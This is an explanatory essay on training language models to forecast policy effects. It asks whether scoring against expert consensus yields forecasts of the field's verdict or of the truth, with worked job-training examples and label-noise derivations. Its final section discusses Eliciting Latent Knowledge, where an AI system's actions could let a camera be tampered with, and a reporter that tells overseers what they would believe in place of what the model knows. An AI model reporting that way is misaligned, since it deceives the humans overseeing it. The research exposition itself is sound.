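# Forecasting expert consensus versus forecasting the truth

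## Three things a policy forecast can be about

A policy forecast is a statement, made in advance and usually as a probability, about what a public policy will do, such as whether a higher minimum wage will reduce employment or a job-training scheme will increase it. Economists and amateur forecasters have made such forecasts for decades, and developers now train language models to make them too. This training requires answers to score the forecasts against. Developers can score forecasts of elections and share prices against events, but they usually can't do this for policies, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy. Question writers therefore often use what researchers later conclude as the answer.

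A model trained against researchers' conclusions could become either a consensus forecaster, whose answers predict what the field will conclude, or an effect forecaster, whose answers give its best estimate of what the policy does. The two would give the same number on many questions. Where they differ, it matters a good deal which one a government has consulted. An invented question shows how the difference arises.

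### The job-training question

Suppose a government plans to subsidise vocational training for unemployed adults, and a minister wants to know whether the subsidy will raise employment by more than two percentage points. That threshold is realistic. The World Bank's *The Iron Law of ALMPs*, by David McKenzie, summarises randomised experiments on active labour market programmes (training, wage subsidies and help with job search) in developing countries. Across the 22 studies that measured employment, the median gain was 2 points and the mean 2.7, so for every hundred people offered a programme, perhaps two get a job because of it.

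The effect of a policy is the change it causes in an outcome, for a stated population, period and comparison. Here the population is the unemployed adults who receive an offer next year, the period ends one year after the course, and the comparison is the same labour market without the subsidy. The effect is the number of extra people in work per hundred offers, minus any jobs that trainees took from other job-seekers. It exists whether or not anyone measures it, but nobody can observe it directly.

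Researchers have estimates instead. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which applicants get a place, and a year after the course the researchers compare the share in work in each group. The difference is the study's estimate, and its standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move it from the true effect. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, where 13 per cent of the untrained group find work anyway, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a programme that truly adds two points could easily produce an estimate of zero or four. McKenzie calculates that a trial would need 6,424 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a two-point gain from 13 per cent. None of the experiments was that large, and 17 of the 22 found no statistically significant effect on employment.

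A meta-analysis averages the estimates from many studies of the same effect, usually giving more weight to the precise ones. Twenty-five trials of the size just described would together have a standard error of about 0.3 points, if they all measured the same thing. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) covers 857 estimates from 207 studies of labour market programmes, many of them in rich countries. Among the studies that measured employment, effects centred between 1 and 3 points in the first year after a programme, between 3 and 5 after one to two years, and between 5 and 12 beyond two years. Whether the effect exceeds two points can therefore depend on when employment is measured, so the definition of the effect should include the period.

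Expert consensus is the position held by a large majority of a field's researchers at a stated date, as measured by a survey, panel or review. A verdict is a yes-or-no answer taken from a consensus or a meta-analysis and used to score a forecast. The minister's question is therefore three questions, and one well-informed forecaster can answer each differently.

| Question | What would settle it | Her probability |
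|---|---|---|
| Effect: does the subsidy put more than two extra people in work per hundred offers? | Nothing that anyone can observe | 50% |
| Meta-analysis: ten years from now, will the pooled estimate for such subsidies exceed two points? | The published figure | 81% |
| Survey: at that date, will more than half of a panel of economists agree that such subsidies add more than two points? | A count of votes | 34% |

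She says 50 per cent because her best guess at the effect is exactly two points, and her uncertainty around it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point.

She expects the pooled estimate to be about a point higher than the effect, mainly because of displacement. A trial compares people who got a place with people who did not. If a trainee takes a job that another jobseeker would have filled, the trial records a gain even though the economy has not gained. McKenzie raises this concern about the experiments, and Card and colleagues concede that their studies at best compare treated with untreated people and leave out the wider labour market.

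Publication selection, the preferential reporting of results that are statistically significant or agree with accepted theory, accounts for a smaller part of her one point. In the 1,000-per-group trial, an estimate has to exceed about three points to count as significant. If the true gain is two, roughly a quarter of trials will exceed three by luck, and if journals printed only those, the printed estimates would average almost four. Selection seems much weaker in research on job programmes. Most of McKenzie's experiments were made public with an insignificant result, and Card and colleagues' tests for publication bias, which look for a lopsided spread of estimates, found nothing significant. McKenzie does describe a milder form, in which researchers who find no overall gain in employment emphasise "quality" jobs or the one subgroup that seems to benefit.

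Field bias is the systematic gap between the effect and what a field's literature or experts report. Our forecaster allows half a point either way for chance and for her uncertainty about the size of this bias. Her forecast of the pooled estimate therefore centres on three points with a standard deviation of about 1.1, which gives an 81 per cent chance that the estimate is above two. Had she expected no field bias, she would have said 50 per cent here as well. A bias-corrected meta-analysis, which also adjusts for selective reporting, would close only part of the gap, because neither published nor unpublished trials capture displacement.

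Her figure for the survey is low because economists can decline to take a side. She gives a majority a 40 per cent chance if the pooled estimate exceeds two points and 10 per cent if it doesn't, and 0.81 × 0.40 + 0.19 × 0.10 is about 0.34. This happens on real panels. When the Kent A. Clark Center, which polls academic economists on policy, asked whether a $9 federal minimum wage would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find a job, 34 per cent agreed, 32 per cent disagreed and 24 per cent were uncertain. Neither side had a majority even when the answers were weighted by each economist's confidence. The wording matters too, because "noticeably" doesn't specify two points or any other number.

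The three probabilities come from one set of beliefs and do not conflict. People go wrong when they treat the answer to one question as the answer to another, as the minister would by reading 81 per cent as the chance that the subsidy clears the bar.

### From a score to a training signal

Forecasting platforms and developers commonly grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1; lower is better. A forecast of 81 per cent scores 0.04 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0.66 if it turns out to be no. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability it believes. To see why, let *p* be the probability a forecaster believes and *q* the one it states. The expected score is

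p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster states. The second term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

But *p* here is the probability of whatever the scorer codes as 1. If that is the verdict of the meta-analysis, our forecaster minimises her expected score by stating 81 per cent. Stating 50 per cent, her sincere view of the effect, would raise that expected score by 0.31², or about 0.10. A proper rule therefore gives her a reason to report her true forecast of the meta-analysis, but no reason to report her view of the effect.

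Calibration also depends on which outcome is scored. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the scored outcome occurs, so it can be checked only over many forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) gives the example that about 30 per cent of the events a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates at 0.7 should fail to happen. Suppose a model answers 81 per cent on each of a hundred questions like the minister's, and 81 of the later meta-analyses come out above the threshold but only 50 of the true effects do. The model is then perfectly calibrated against the verdicts of the meta-analyses but badly overconfident about what the policies achieve.

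For a language model, the score becomes a training signal, the label or reward used to score the model's answers during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on live questions about coming events. The model searches for information and states a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program codes it as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It then gives a reward equal to minus the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (the negative Brier score). The best reward is 0 and the worst is −1, which is also the reward for an answer with no valid probability. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely. *AlphaBet* (2026) also uses the negative Brier score and adds a reward for well-formed answers and tool calls.

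The method works on ordinary events. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way, which improved its Brier score by 27 per cent and halved its calibration error. The trained model forecast better than a model from the same family seven times its size. The form of the reward matters. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one should produce overconfidence. A model that assigns yes a 60 per cent probability does best under that reward by answering yes every time, and gains nothing by reporting its uncertainty.

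All of these systems take their labels from events. A developer who wants to train a model on policy effects has to put something in the outcome's place, and if verdicts go there, then as far as the reward is concerned the developer is training a consensus forecaster. (Whether such a model also forms its own estimate of the effect is a further question, about learning and not about scoring.)

### Why a field's later view serves as the answer

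The most obvious reason is that a policy's effect is never an event that can be observed. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue that forecasting tournaments have neglected policy evaluation partly because questions about the causal impact of policies can rarely be "objectively 'resolved'".

A pair of conditional questions doesn't remove the difficulty, because only one of the conditions can be met. Metaculus' *If the federal minimum wage is $10 or less* (2021) asked members of the online forecasting platform what share of the US population would be employed in 2025 under that condition. A companion question asked the same for a minimum wage between $10 and $15. The federal minimum stayed at $7.25, so only the first condition was met, and Metaculus annulled the companion question.

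Even if the forecasts for both branches are good, the difference between them may not be the policy's effect. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a government may be most likely to impose a mask mandate when deaths are already rising, so a forecaster who is convinced that mandates save lives can still reasonably predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. A question writer can fix the wording by asking about a mandate imposed immediately, with all else equal, but the question is then about the mandate's effect, which no later event will settle.

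Forecasts of a policy's effects can also take a long time to score. Card and colleagues note that governments have run training programmes and employment subsidies for well over 50 years, yet credible evidence of what the programmes cause has arrived only in recent decades. Just 16 per cent of the paper's estimates measure effects more than two years after a programme ends. Training a model is slow when rewards come late and rarely. A developer can use a published review immediately, by asking a model about it while withholding everything written after some earlier date, much as Turtel and colleagues do with events. An expert poll can have a fixed deadline. Metaculus' *In Dec 2026, what will be the median of experts' beliefs* (2025), on the animal welfare benefit of investing in cultured meat, closes on 1 January 2027 and is due to resolve ten days later.

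Some policies also cannot be tested by experiment. The Kent A. Clark Center has asked Chad Syverson and the other economists on its panel whether, ten years after the Brexit referendum, the United Kingdom has grown substantially less than it would have inside the European Union. Because nobody can observe how the United Kingdom would have grown had it stayed, the economists' votes may be the closest thing to a correct answer that forecasts on this question can ever be scored against.

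Question writers who use expert judgement in this way are sometimes open about it. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, wanted to know whether cheaper plant-based burgers would lead people to eat fewer chickens. It found seven recent papers with estimates. Counting only the significant results, chicken consumption fell as plant-based meat got cheaper in two studies and rose in two others. The Unjournal's forecasting community then put two versions of the question on Metaculus. *If the price of the highest-quality hamburger-imitating plant products fell by 10%* asks about the effect itself, as a percentage change in the number of chickens eaten worldwide in 2030. *Predict experts' beliefs* asks what experts will believe about that change. Under the rule in The Unjournal's question list, *Is cultured meat development a good investment from an animal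 welfare POV?*, the experts' version resolves around December 2026 to the median of the "linearly aggregated beliefs" that The Unjournal's evaluators and experts have stated. Linear aggregation here means adding the experts' probability distributions and rescaling the total to one.

### What a consensus is worth as evidence

Consensus is often the best available evidence about a policy's effect. No experiment in McKenzie's collection could reliably detect a two-point gain, and the typical gain became visible only when McKenzie looked at all 22 together. Pooling also allows checks that are impossible within a single study. Card and colleagues, for instance, compared randomised with non-experimental studies and found that the two gave similar average effects.

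Work that shapes a consensus has usually survived many critics as well. Card and colleagues thank five referees and nine seminar and conference audiences, and their data are public, so rivals can check them. An average over 207 studies also depends very little on any one author's habits or politics, unlike the judgement of a lone economist or model. In a mature science, there can be almost no difference between the consensus and the truth. Metaculus' *Will the majority of leading cosmologists in 2030 agree that the evidence* (2020) asks about majority opinion on whether the universe's expansion is accelerating. Its 94 forecasters put the chance of agreement at 99 per cent, and presumably few of them would give a very different probability that the expansion is in fact accelerating. A model that departs from a consensus like that one probably contains a mistake.

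The worry is about errors that researchers share, because averaging only cancels errors that differ from study to study. In the job-training example, pooling 25 trials cuts the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.3, but if every trial misses a point of displacement, the average misses it too, while looking far more precise. Adding checkers helps less if they learned the same methods and work with the same kind of data. A panel's vote may add little to a meta-analysis that most of its members have read. Researchers have measured field bias and found that its size varies a good deal between fields.

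The plant-based burger example shows how a shared error could enter an answer key. Four of the seven studies rely on US grocery or household scanner data, in which prices change for reasons that also affect demand. Bray and colleagues (2024), cited by The Unjournal, compared a randomised pricing experiment in Midwestern grocery stores with the standard methods economists apply to such data. Shoppers in the experiment responded only weakly to price, but the standard methods, applied to comparable stores, suggested a much stronger response. Someone forecasting the effect of cheaper burgers has to decide how much to trust that experiment, whereas someone forecasting the experts' median has to guess how much the experts will trust it.

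## Theory: when predicting the consensus also predicts the effect

The forecaster in the job-training example expected the pooled estimate to be about a point too high, so she forecast a higher number for the meta-analysis than for the effect. A model trained on many published estimates will likewise learn to include their errors in its forecasts if those errors follow a pattern. A short derivation shows which kinds of error average out in training and which end up in the model's answers.

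### Forecasting a number

Let *C* be the estimate that the field eventually publishes. It has three parts:

C = θ + b + e.

Here θ is the effect, *b* is the field bias, and *e* is noise, meaning chance error that averages zero whatever the question. Let *x* stand for everything the model has to go on when it answers, including the wording of the question and whatever it has read. If the developer penalises an answer *m* by its squared error, (C − m)², the expected penalty is

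E[(C − m)² | x] = Var(C | x) + (E[C | x] − m)².

E[C | x] is the average published estimate across all the questions that look alike to the model, and Var(C | x) measures the spread around that average. The spread doesn't depend on *m*, so the model minimises its penalty by answering E[C | x]. Because the noise averages zero,

E[C | x] = E[θ | x] + E[b | x].

An effect forecaster would answer E[θ | x], its best estimate of the effect. A model trained on published estimates answers with that number plus whatever bias it can predict. (This is a result about answers. Whether the model also holds the two terms separately somewhere inside is another matter.)

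Noise mostly increases the amount of data a model needs. A model that learns from a hundred meta-analyses like the one in the job-training example can average their standard error of 0.3 points down to about 0.03 if the errors are independent, but averaging doesn't reduce a bias that they all share. Bias that the model can't predict behaves like noise. If researchers err upwards on some questions and downwards on others, and nothing in *x* indicates which, then E[b | x] is zero and the same answer is best for both targets.

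A constant bias is easy to correct. If a field overstates every effect by one point, the developer can subtract one point from every answer, and the model ranks policies correctly even without the correction. To measure the bias, *b*, the developer needs a modest number of policies whose effects somebody has also measured by a better method. The average gap between the published estimates and these measurements estimates *b*.

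Subtracting the average bias doesn't work when the bias depends on the politics of a question or on the theory behind it. If a field overstates the effects of policies its members favour by one point and understates the effects of policies they dislike by one point, the average bias across an even mix of policies is zero. A developer who checks only the average will find nothing to subtract. But if the field favours training and dislikes wage subsidies, and the true employment gains are two points for training and three for subsidies, the published estimates will centre on three for training and two for subsidies. A government that relies on the model to choose between them will fund training, the less effective programme.

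A more capable model can make this worse. A weak model that can't identify which policies the researchers favour predicts no bias for any of them, and its answers are right on average. A stronger model that can identify them will add a point to some answers and take a point off others, because doing so lowers its penalty. The average of E[b | x]² can rise but never fall as *x* includes more information. The stronger model will probably also have more information about the effects, which may outweigh the bias it has learned, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

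### Forecasting a verdict

Many labels are verdicts, coded yes or no. Take a claim such as "the subsidy raises employment by more than two points", and let *p* be the probability that it is true, given what the model knows. Let *s* be the chance that the field says yes if the claim is true, and *c* the chance that it says no if the claim is false. Researchers can reach a yes by being right about a true claim or wrong about a false one, so

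P(verdict yes) = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p).

Epidemiologists use the same formula for diagnostic tests, where *s* is the test's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for the share of people who test positive when the test is sometimes wrong. The formula also appears in machine learning, where *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves that a classifier trained on faulty yes-or-no labels learns a probability that is a straight-line function of the true one.

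Suppose the claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the field endorses 90 per cent of true claims but rejects only 60 per cent of false ones. Then *p* = 0.30, *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.6, and the chance of a yes is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55. So the field is more likely than not to endorse the claim, even though it is probably false.

If a forecaster states a probability that differs from that of the scored outcome, their expected Brier score rises by the square of the difference. Stating 0.55 when the probability is 0.30, or the reverse, adds 0.25², or 0.0625. Which of the two answers gives the lower expected score depends on what the scorer counts as the outcome.

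| Stated probability | Expected Brier score on the verdict | Expected Brier score on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.2725 |

A penalty of 0.0625 is large. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25, and an answer of 0.30, the correct probability that the claim is true, scores worse than that when judged against the verdict. Training on verdicts would push a model quite firmly away from 0.30.

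With these values of *s* and *c*, the formula reduces to 0.40 + 0.50*p*. The chance of a yes rises from 40 per cent for a claim that is certainly false to 90 per cent for one that is certainly true. The verdict forecast equals the probability of truth only at *p* = 0.80. It crosses 50 per cent at *p* = 0.20, so when a claim's chance of being true is between 20 and 50 per cent, a consensus forecaster leans towards yes while an effect forecaster leans towards no.

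The damage is milder when a field errs equally often in both directions. With *s* and *c* both at 0.8, the 30 per cent claim gets a verdict forecast of 38 per cent, which is too high but still on the right side of a half. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves the general version. Symmetric errors leave the most probable answer unchanged, even if the error rate differs from question to question, but the probabilities a model learns are on average less certain than they should be. (For yes-or-no questions, this requires the field to be right more than half the time.)

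Errors in policy research are unlikely to be symmetric, because a bias in the field's numbers makes one kind of mistaken verdict much more common than the other. The job-training forecaster's beliefs, with a bias of one point and a threshold of two, imply that *s* is almost 1 and *c* is about 0.37. Researchers would almost never miss a subsidy whose effect is above the threshold, but they would wrongly judge most of those below it to be above it. Even when the bias is constant, the error rates depend on the question. If her best guess at the effect had been zero instead of two, all else equal, *c* would have been about 0.83, because a one-point bias seldom lifts such a small effect over the threshold.

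### Working back from the verdict to the truth

A developer who knew *s* and *c* could undo the distortion. Writing *v* for the model's forecast of the verdict and solving the formula for *p* gives

p = (v − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

In the example this is (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.50, which is again 0.30. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the same inverse for error rates that vary from case to case. The inverse fails when *s* and *c* add up to 1. Researchers are then as likely to say yes to a false claim as to a true one, so their verdict gives no information about whether the claim is true.

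Developers seldom know *s* or *c*. The maker of a diagnostic test can try it on people whose infection a better method has already confirmed or ruled out. To do the same in policy research, developers would need a large set of claims whose truth had been established independently, along with the field's verdict on each. If such sets were common, nobody would need to use verdicts as labels. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) can assume known error rates because earlier experiments supplied them for its laboratory data on protein variants. The paper notes that in other applications the rates may be unknown, or may depend on features of the case as well as on the true answer. The political colouring of a policy claim is one such feature.

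Rough guesses at the rates don't help much. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the usual correction treats a test's accuracy as certain, which it never is. In the running example, a developer who believes that *c* is 0.5 would convert the forecast of 0.55 into a probability of about 0.13, while one who believes that *c* is 0.7 would get 0.42. Izbicki and colleagues also point out that the correction can produce impossible answers. With *s* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.6, a verdict forecast of 0.35 becomes a probability of −0.10, a sign that those error rates are wrong for that question.

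Even with the right rates, the conversion applies only to a forecast made before the verdict. Somebody who has already seen a yes needs the probability that the claim is true given that yes. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for this probability, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value. In the example it is 0.27 / 0.55, or 49 per cent. A no is much more reliable, since a claim that the field rejects is false with probability 0.42 / 0.45, or 93 per cent. A minister could therefore safely drop a policy that this field had rejected, but one it had endorsed would have only about an even chance of working.

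### Why calibration doesn't expose field bias

A developer can't detect even a bias this large by comparing forecasts with verdicts, however many there are. In one imaginary field, researchers never make mistakes, and 55 per cent of the claims they examine are true. In another, 30 per cent of the claims are true, and researchers err at the rates in the running example. Researchers in both fields reach about 55 yes verdicts in every hundred. A model that answers 55 per cent to every question is perfectly calibrated against the verdicts in both fields and gets the same Brier score in each.

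Any other statistic that a developer computes from forecasts and verdicts alone will also be the same in the two fields, because the verdicts follow the same probabilities in both. More data only makes the estimate of the 55 per cent more precise. To tell the fields apart, the developer needs evidence about the effects that doesn't come from the verdicts.

The check can also mislead a developer. An effect forecaster working on the second field would give a probability of 30 per cent, and 55 per cent of those questions would resolve yes. The forecaster would look badly calibrated, and a developer who trusted that result would retrain it until it gave 55 per cent. The models that Turtel and colleagues trained on ordinary events do not have this problem, because their label is the event itself and *s* and *c* are both close to 1.

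### When the field's future view is the right target

So far the field has been making mistakes that the model could foresee. Suppose instead that it makes none of that kind, and that it reports a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) instead of a verdict. Call the field's future credence *F*. If researchers are calibrated, and if by then they have taken into account everything the model knows now along with whatever they have since learned, then

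E[F | x] = p.

The model's best forecast of the field's future credence is *p*, its own present probability that the claim is true. Suppose that *p* is 0.30 and that the next decade of research will move the field's credence to either 0.90 or 0.10. The probability of ending at 0.90 must then be 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30. If the model assigned a higher probability to that outcome, it would already have reason to raise *p*. A forecaster can't expect well-founded opinion to move in a particular direction without first moving its own probability that way.

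For the equality to hold on each question, calibrated researchers must also use the information available to the model. If half of all claims are true, researchers who answer 50 per cent to every question are perfectly calibrated. But a model with enough information to give one claim a 30 per cent chance of being true would still have to predict 50 per cent for the field. In the numerical case, the same two conditions make E[b | x] zero.

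Philosophers reached this result through a question about rational belief. Bas van Fraassen's "Belief and the Will" (1984) proposed a principle called Reflection. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, paraphrases it roughly as requiring that a person's present credence equal her expected future credence. In 1988, Haim Gaifman applied a similar idea to experts. If you learn that an expert gives a claim a probability of 70 per cent, you adopt 70 per cent yourself. Your present credence then equals the expected value of the expert's probability, which is the equation above.

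Reflection has well-known counterexamples. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose cases mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would distort his judgement. Ulysses had no reason to adopt on shore the opinions he expected to hold while hearing the song. A model that can predict how political loyalty or a fashionable theory will distort a field's judgement is in a similar position, and its E[b | x] isn't zero.

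### Trusting an expert without matching the expert

Reflection has another weakness that matters for training. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show that it fails when an expert is modest, meaning less than certain that its own opinions are the ones worth deferring to, as most economists presumably are. They propose a weaker standard, under which you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which says that if you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should also be at least *t*.

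An expert can meet this standard and still be a poor training target. In one of their examples, you think two possibilities, *a* and *b*, are equally likely. If *a* is true, the expert gives it 90 per cent. If *b* is true, the expert gives *b* 80 per cent and *a* 20 per cent. The expert is closer to the truth than you are in either case, so you should be happy to let the expert make any decision for you. But the expert's expected credence in *a* is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A model trained to predict this expert in advance would therefore give *a* 55 per cent, when its chance of being true is 50 per cent.

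The opposite can happen too. Suppose the expert always gives 80 per cent to whichever possibility is false. The expected credence in *a* is now 50 per cent, so the model's answer is right, although anyone who followed the expert's advice would lose every bet. The equation E[F | x] = p is about averages, so whether it holds for a field does not show whether that field's advice is worth following.

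Dorst and colleagues give the most troubling example for a developer in a footnote. Suppose you think a claim has a 40 per cent chance of being true. The expert will say either 90 per cent or 40 per cent, and you consider the two equally likely. When the expert says 90, the claim is true 80 per cent of the time, and when the expert says 40, it is never true. The expert's expected Brier score is 0.165 and yours is 0.24, so you do better to wait for the expert's answer. But a model trained to forecast that answer before it arrives will predict 65 per cent, halfway between 90 and 40. Its expected Brier score on the truth is 0.3025, which is worse than the score you would get by ignoring the expert and keeping your own estimate.

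The expert in that example has a better Brier score than you on every proposition, yet doesn't qualify for even the weakest form of trust that Dorst and colleagues consider. A field's good record is therefore a stronger reason to consult its findings once they exist than to train a model to anticipate them. The LessWrong post *local trust* describes a case where Alice is overconfident when she says 75 per cent, but you do better by letting her choose than by choosing yourself. You would let Alice decide without adopting her 75 per cent as your own estimate, but a model trained on her answers learns to reproduce that number.

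Dorst and colleagues add that most real deference is local, meaning limited to certain questions. People trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The same is presumably true of a research field, which may deserve full trust on how long a training programme takes to show benefits but less on questions where its members have a political stake.

### Rounding a credence to a verdict

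Even an ideal field's view is not an ideal target if it is rounded to yes or no. Suppose researchers are calibrated and fully informed, and are certain to end up 80 per cent confident in a claim. A rule that codes anything above 50 per cent as yes will always produce a yes label. A model trained on these labels learns to answer 100 per cent, although a fifth of such claims are false. Its expected Brier score against the truth is 0.20, whereas an answer of 80 per cent would score 0.16.

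The verdict is yes whether the claim is true or false, even though nobody in this example is biased. That makes *s* 1 and *c* 0, so the inverse formula divides by zero. A field certain to end at 60 per cent would produce the same labels as the one certain to end at 80 per cent, and no correction can recover the difference.

How far rounding moves a forecast depends on how the research will turn out. Suppose a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true and the field is ideal. If the evidence never improves and the field stays at 30 per cent, the chance of a yes verdict is zero. If research will take the field to either 90 or 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, the chance is 25 per cent. If research will either refute the claim outright or leave the field barely above 50 per cent, the chance is just under 60 per cent. The correct forecast of the verdict can therefore be anything from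 0 to almost 60 per cent, even though the claim's probability of being true is 30 per cent in all three cases. Rounding is harmless only where the field will end up nearly certain one way or the other, because the verdict and the truth then almost always agree.

The simplest remedy is to keep *F* as a number instead of rounding it. If the developer scores the model on its squared distance from *F*, the derivation for numerical forecasts applies and the best answer is E[F | x]. A count of votes doesn't solve the problem, because each voter has already rounded. If forty economists are each 60 per cent confident in a claim, and each votes for whatever they think more likely, the vote will be a unanimous yes. The Kent A. Clark Center's panel loses less information, since its members can answer "uncertain" and state how confident they are. The Unjournal avoids rounding at this stage by asking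 its experts for probability distributions.

### Peirce and the final opinion

Someone might object that consensus and truth don't really differ, because truth is whatever competent researchers eventually agree on. The best-known version of this view comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) defines truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples is the speed of light, which some researchers measure from the transits of Venus, some from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results differ at first but move towards the same value as each researcher improves their methods.

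If that definition is right, a perfect forecast of the final opinion is a perfect forecast of the truth. Peirce did not think this was true of the opinion at any given date. In the same essay he granted that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, and that all of humanity might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasts. Such a proposition would still be false, because investigation carried far enough would have overturned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) traces how Peirce later made this more explicit. By 1901 he described truth as an ideal limit towards which endless investigation would bring scientific belief, and truth in this sense doesn't require anyone ever to agree.

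Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, explains that Peirce uses the "end" of inquiry to mean its aim, not the moment it stops. Legg compares inquiry to calculating π, where each further decimal place brings the figure closer but the calculation never finishes. The comparison slightly overstates how steadily research approaches its limit. Cheryl Misak, a leading defender of Peirce, concedes that inquiry can go badly wrong for generations.

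Peirce's view also has to account for facts that no one will ever recover. Critics cite the number of times Winston Churchill sneezed on a certain day in 1941. A policy's effect is somewhat similar, since nobody can count the jobs that would have existed without the subsidy. Peirce answered that people are bad at judging what inquiry can't discover. The philosopher Auguste Comte said science could never discover the chemical composition of the stars, but the spectroscope soon made it possible. On Peirce's account, there can be a truth about the subsidy's effect even if no method available today would find it.

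According to Legg, Richard Rorty, a later pragmatist, thought that consistent pragmatists should aim only for beliefs that are well justified or that their current peers accept, because no one can experience the infinite long run. On this view, a consensus forecaster leaves nothing out. A minister probably wouldn't accept it, though, because whether the subsidy helps an unemployed person find work doesn't depend on what economists currently agree about.

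In the notation of the numerical case, Peirce hopes that *b* and *e* both shrink towards zero as inquiry continues. Larger samples are enough to shrink *e*, but shrinking *b* usually takes a different method, such as counting the jobseekers whom the trainees displaced, and Peirce doesn't say when that will happen. A training label has to be set at some date, so a developer who resolves the minister's question in 2036 trains the model on whatever bias the field still has then.

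## Theory: whether training on expert answers yields a model's own estimate

The formulas for the best-scoring answer don't show how a model arrives at it. A model that forecasts a pooled estimate of three points for the job-training subsidy may have estimated that the subsidy adds two points, then added one for bias. Or it may have learned how economists reason about such programmes without forming a separate estimate of the effect. A developer could hope to recover the two-point estimate only in the first case.

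*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the general problem of getting a model to report its latent knowledge, meaning information that it uses in its computation but doesn't reveal in its answers. The paper doesn't formally define what it means for a model to "know" something, but it gives informal signs. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions.

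### The vault and its two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that operates a vault protecting a diamond, while a camera shows people the room. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to human judges. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for this to predict the video correctly, but the judges see only a diamond that appears to be safe.

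The developers therefore add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on situations that people fully understand, because people would give wrong answers in other situations. They hope that the reporter will also learn to answer correctly in those harder cases.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human judge each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters.

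The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and describes its position in the human's terms. If the diamond is in the robber's pack, the direct translator reports that, whatever the camera shows. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe. If the fake is convincing, it answers that the diamond is safe.

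In the easy cases, a person who watches the video reaches the right belief, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. The labels therefore can't determine which reporter training will produce. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any possible situation where it fails, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows that training on correct human answers can produce a simulator, but they do not estimate how often it will.

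### The same problem with policy effects

Suppose a model learns to predict monthly employment records for every town in a country, and its internal computation reflects the fact that offering job training to a hundred people raises total employment by two. Trials of the training programme give a figure of three because they miss displacement, where trainees take jobs that other people would have had. When asked about the effect, a direct translator would report the two reflected in the model's computation, while a human simulator would reason from the trials as an economist would and answer three. Both would give the same answer for a programme that displaces nobody.

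Suppose experts have reached verdicts on the 1,000 yes-or-no claims in the training set, the translator is always right, the simulator always matches the experts, and both answer with certainty. If the experts are right about every claim, both reporters get a perfect Brier score of 0 against the experts' verdicts. If the experts are wrong about 50, the translator's score rises to 0.05 while the simulator's stays at 0. A developer who could identify and remove those 50 claims would only restore the tie. The reporters would then differ only on claims outside the training set that experts get wrong, and the developer has no correct labels for those.

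The comparison with the vault may give a language model too much credit, because it assumes that the model has the knowledge to report. A model that only has to predict published estimates needs the sum of the effect and the field bias, θ + *b*, and gains nothing by working out the two terms separately. Separating them would help if the model also had to predict data that contain θ without the same bias, such as total employment in towns that adopted the subsidy. Even then, two extra jobs per hundred offers are hard to detect among all the other changes in a town's employment. A model trained mostly on what people have written about policies could predict that writing very well without having its own estimate of the effect.

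Christiano and colleagues had a related worry that it could become increasingly unclear whether large language models "are using words to directly explain their own beliefs" or are predicting what a human would say.

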